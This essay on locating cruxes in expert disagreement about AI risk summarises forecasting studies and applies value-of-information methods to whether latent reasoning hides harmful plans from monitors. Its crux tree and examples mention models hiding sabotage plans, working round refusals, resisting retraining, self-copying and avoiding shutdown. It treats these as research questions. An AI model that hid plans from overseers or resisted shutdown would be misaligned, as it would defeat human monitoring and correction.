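Calculating a single expected gap requires a probability for C, which the two also disagree about. The geometric mean of their odds gives 21%. The expected gap is then 0.21 × 5 + 0.79 × 8, or about 7.4 points, roughly half the original gap. The Forecasting Research Institute calls its version of this expected reduction the value of discrimination. It is negative for a question whose answer would probably push two people further apart.

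### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

The largest attempt to find such cruxes for AI risk took place in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI, mostly recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

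Participants argued on a forum and had a video call with a member of the other side every two weeks. On the calls, each had to summarise the other's views and then look for cruxes. The organisers and participants came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each, and set aside around an hour for each of four questions. All but one of the questions would have an answer by 2030.

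The larger question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussions contributed little to this small convergence. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to governments and the public taking AI more seriously that spring.

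The strongest crux for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a worried participant, counting both the ten-minute and the one-hour versions. For the pair in the middle of the ranking, the answers were:

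| | Sceptic | Worried participant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% |
| Risk of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Risk of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% |
| Overall risk | 0.20% | 22.9% |

Rosenberg and colleagues expected this question to reduce the pair's gap by 5%, from 22.7 points to about 21.5. They used logarithmic measures, which give more weight to a move from 0.1% to 0.2% than to one from 15% to 18%. A plain weighted average of the two possible gaps is 21.7 points.

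Nearly all of that narrowing would come from the worried participant becoming slightly less worried if evaluators found nothing. The sceptic's estimate would barely change whatever the evaluators found. The invented crux above scores 9.3% on the logarithmic measure of information, about the same as on the squared one. That is high by this study's standards, since the best question scored 5.3% for the typical worried participant and 9.5% for the typical sceptic.

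Some popular topics were poor cruxes. The median person on each side would not change their estimate of the risk after learning whether American economic growth averaged at least 4% a year, or whether the government required tests of AI systems before release. On a longer-term question, ten participants said that catastrophe would be more likely if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, eight said it would be less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some saw such growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign that people could control powerful AI. Two people can therefore give the same probability for a crux and still change their estimates of the risk in opposite directions when they learn the answer.

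### How reliable are these answers?

Participants had to predict how they would react to news that might never come, and nobody knows how good people are at this. When asked briefly about two events in which AI killed increasing numbers of people, the median worried participant put the risk of catastrophe at 37% if that happened. After about an hour on the question, the median was 17%. This was below the group's starting estimate, so the scenario that had first raised the estimate now lowered it. Several worried participants also said beforehand that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, while others lowered theirs during the project because of policy.

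Ambiguous wording also caused trouble. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement asked what a model would have to do to count as copying itself in the METR question. It might only have to start new copies when someone switched one off, or it might have to break into secured computing clusters, which is far harder. A sceptic who imagines the easy version and a worried expert who imagines the hard one would seem to disagree about what the evidence means, even though they might react the same way to any particular event.

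### Conditional trees

The Institute's related project on conditional trees deals with sequences of events, whereas the organisers of the adversarial collaboration did not ask how participants would react if several cruxes came true together. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named an event by about 2030 that would change it substantially. The event had to be at least 10% likely. Supposing that this event had happened, the interviewee then named a later one that would change the probability again.

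In the resulting tree, each branch is a possible history and each end point has its own probability of extinction. The team turned the interviews into 75 precisely worded questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and the team shortlisted some for slower forecasts. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms.

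That comparison somewhat favours the interviews, because the platforms' users hadn't chosen their questions to be informative about extinction. All eight superforecasters were also sceptics, who put the risk at 0.25% on average, and one strong opinion could dominate an average. But the best platform question provided only 0.28% of the information an oracle would, so popularity is evidently a poor guide to which questions matter.

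One of the best questions that would resolve by 2030 was whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections or housing. If this happened, the superforecasters' estimate of the risk would be about 13 times as high, and the experts' about 1.9 times as high. Multiplying the groups' average estimates by these factors gives roughly 3% and 32%, so the two groups would still be far apart.

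McCaslin and colleagues asked the superforecasters about all 16 combinations of answers to four of the best questions. This shows whether two warnings together are worse than either alone, but the number of combinations doubles with each added question. A panel on latent reasoning could do this for perhaps three or four cruxes.

### Disagreement between experts and uncertainty within them

Before organisers spend weeks looking for cruxes, they should check how much of the uncertainty comes from disagreement at all. On a panel such as LEAP, where experts give a range of dates for some events, the organisers can split the spread of the combined forecast into two parts:

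Total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' means

Suppose one expert expects leading companies to adopt latent reasoning in 2028, with a standard deviation of 2 years, and another expects it in 2036, with a standard deviation of 4 years. The average variance within their forecasts is (4 + 16)/2 = 10. Their means each lie 4 years from the midpoint, so the variance between them is 16. Disagreement makes up 16/26, or 62%, of the total variance, so it would be worth finding out why they differ. If both had expected 2032, with their standard deviations unchanged, all the variance would come from each expert's own uncertainty. They would have no disagreement about the expected date to resolve, and both would need more evidence.

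The same formula works for a yes-or-no event if each expert's variance is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that expert gives. But it makes disagreement about small risks look unimportant. For the worried expert at 20% and the sceptic at 4.8%, disagreement accounts for only 5% of the total variance, although one risk is about four times the other. Someone choosing between architectures should therefore look at the ratio between experts' answers as well as the share of variance due to disagreement.

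### Thirteen arguments about a move to latent reasoning

The debate about latent reasoning already contains many possible cruxes. A researcher who spent a year discussing whether leading companies will move to it collected six arguments that they will and seven that they won't. Some are hard to use as cruxes. The comparison with human thought appears on both sides, because some people report thinking without words while most find it hard to stop using them. Another argument, that a model able to reason in hidden states can do everything a text-reasoning model can and more, may be true in principle whatever companies do, so no event by 2030 would settle it.

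Three stronger arguments lead to questions with answers. The main technical argument against a move concerns parallel training. When a transformer trains on existing text, every word is already available, so the hardware can process all the positions at once. With latent feedback, each position needs the finished state from the one before, and the hardware has to work through them in order. Developers can shorten the chains during training or, as Wang and colleagues did, add the feedback late. The results so far come from fairly small models, so a forecaster could ask:

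> By the end of 2028, will a published test show that a model with latent feedback and at least 100 billion parameters matches an ordinary transformer's scores when trained for no longer on the same hardware?

An argument on the other side is that post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, now uses much more of the computation. Laboratories used to spend about 100 times as much on pre-training, but the announcement of xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 seemed to imply that the two stages had used about the same amount. In reinforcement learning a model has to generate its attempts one token at a time anyway, so latent feedback gives up less there. The question could be:

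> Will a named research group estimate that the highest-scoring model at the end of 2028 used at least three times as much computation in post-training as in pre-training?

Readable reasoning also has business value. Customers use it to see why a model ignored an instruction, and companies use it to build detectors for misuse. One user reported switching to a different model because its visible reasoning made it easier to write good prompts, even though it wasn't smarter. Another participant in the discussion doubts that any laboratory would give up capability for such benefits. Researchers could test their size within months:

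> If researchers randomly choose half of 200 software developers to see a model's full reasoning, will that half repair at least 20% more failed tasks in a day than the other half?

A "yes" would be weaker evidence against latent reasoning than it seems, because a model with a hidden channel can still write ordinary text, and that text might satisfy customers.

All three questions are about adoption, and even a good crux about adoption can provide very little information about danger. Suppose an expert gives the parallel-training question a 40% chance of a "yes". She puts the chance that companies adopt latent reasoning at 80% if the answer is "yes" and 30% if it is "no", or 50% overall. The answer would give her 24% of the information she would get from learning for certain whether companies adopt it. If she puts the risk of harm at 20% with adoption and 10% without, a "yes" would raise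 her overall risk from 15% to 18%, and a "no" would lower it to 13%. The answer would therefore give her only 0.5% of the information she would get from learning for certain whether harm occurs. If the answer is related to harm only through adoption, it also gives her no information about which architecture is more dangerous.

### A tree of cruxes about architecture

Separating the cruxes by what they bear on makes this kind of mistake harder. The tree below has four branches, each ending in questions that someone could settle:

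```
How much harm will latent reasoning cause?
|
+-- ADOPTION: will leading companies use it?
|     +-- Can a large model with latent feedback train as fast
|     |   as an ordinary transformer?
|     +-- Does post-training use most of the computation?
|     +-- Does readable reasoning help customers much?
|
+-- READABILITY: how much less can people read?
|     +-- If two models differ only in latent feedback, how many
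|     |   more sabotage plans does a reader of the text miss?
|     +-- Does the written text still affect the final answer?
|
+-- GOAL-DIRECTEDNESS: will the model pursue harmful aims?
|     +-- After the same training, does the latent model more often
|     |   keep looking for ways round a refusal?
|     +-- Does it more often protect a goal from retraining?
|
+-- SUBSTITUTES: what else could catch a bad plan?
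      +-- How many plans can researchers decode from hidden states?
      +-- How much sabotage does a monitor catch from actions alone?
```

Known disputes fall on different branches. The experts UK AISI interviewed disagreed about adoption and about how far monitoring an AI's actions can replace reading its thoughts, while Byrnes's worry about brain-like agents is largely about goal-directedness. People who focus on different branches can argue for a long time without contradicting each other.

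If the experts put a probability on each branch, they can calculate where they differ. In this invented example, each probability assumes that the rows above it have come true:

| Branch | Worried expert | Sceptic | Ratio | Share of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies adopt latent reasoning | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 11% |
| A model forms a harmful plan | 20% | 2% | 10 | 62% |
| Anyone reading its text misses the plan | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 3% |
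| The substitutes miss it too | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 24% |
| All four happen | 5.4% | 0.13% | 42 | 100% |

Because the probabilities multiply, each row's share of the gap is the logarithm of its ratio divided by the logarithm of the total ratio. Most of the gap between these two experts comes from their disagreement about whether models will form harmful plans. Agreeing on whether people can read hidden reasoning would close almost none of it.

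Their tenfold disagreement about the chance of a harmful plan may not matter for the choice of architecture, because it affects both designs equally and cancels out when they are compared. Suppose she thinks a reader would miss 30% of harmful plans if the model had to reason in text, and he says 40%, while their estimates of the chances of a plan forming and of the substitutes missing it stay the same. Then latent reasoning makes an undetected plan 3 times as likely on her numbers and 2 times as likely on his. The disagreement would no longer cancel out if one of them thought latent reasoning itself made harmful plans more likely, so an interviewer should ask for the chance of a harmful plan separately for each design.

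### Do differences of outlook drive the gap?

Many people think this search for cruxes misses the real cause of disagreement. They think experts differ about AI because they reason differently about the future in general, which no single fact will change.

The adversarial collaboration gives this objection considerable support. The sceptics tended to start from how slowly the world usually changes, and said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. The worried participants started from what happened to other species when humans arrived, and said that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each side could summarise the other's best arguments well.

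The two sides also trusted different people. For the worried group, the most informative question that would be settled by 2030 was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. The median sceptic would learn nothing from the answer. In one pair, the worried participant would go from 30% to 15% if the researchers changed their minds and to about 34% if they didn't, while the sceptic would stay close to zero either way. Both thought the researchers were unlikely to change their minds, so they expected the answer to widen the gap between their own estimates.

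The 2022 tournament of experts and superforecasters had a similar result. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, did not materially change either group's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute has found the two groups about equally accurate so far, so their record does not show whose outlook to prefer.

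However, a small effect from each 2030 question doesn't prove that facts are unimportant. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect to change her estimate much, because if she saw more than a 10% chance of news that would raise it above 1%, it should already be higher than 0.1%. Several modest cruxes could also add up, and some pairs did have strong ones. For one sceptic at 1.1% and one worried participant at 30%, the METR question alone would remove 23% of the disagreement in expectation. The organisers chose participants for their strong disagreement, so ordinary researchers may be easier to bring into agreement.

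Much of the dispute also seems to be about timing. Both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the worried group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The forecasters' outlook probably influences those dates, but events will gradually show which are wrong.

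*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars in other fields who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% described some change, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned under what conditions each side's theory held, which comparing a single probability before and after would not show. These are self-reports, and people may not be good judges of whether they have changed their minds.

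When comparing architectures, a general belief that the world changes slowly should matter less, because it lowers the estimated danger of both designs. Distrust of theory should still matter, because the case against latent reasoning depends heavily on an argument about where long plans have to leave traces. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their views more than such arguments, and the worried participants said they would relax somewhat if the demonstrations never came. An experiment on two models that differ only in latent feedback could therefore change either side's views, provided they agree beforehand on what result would count.
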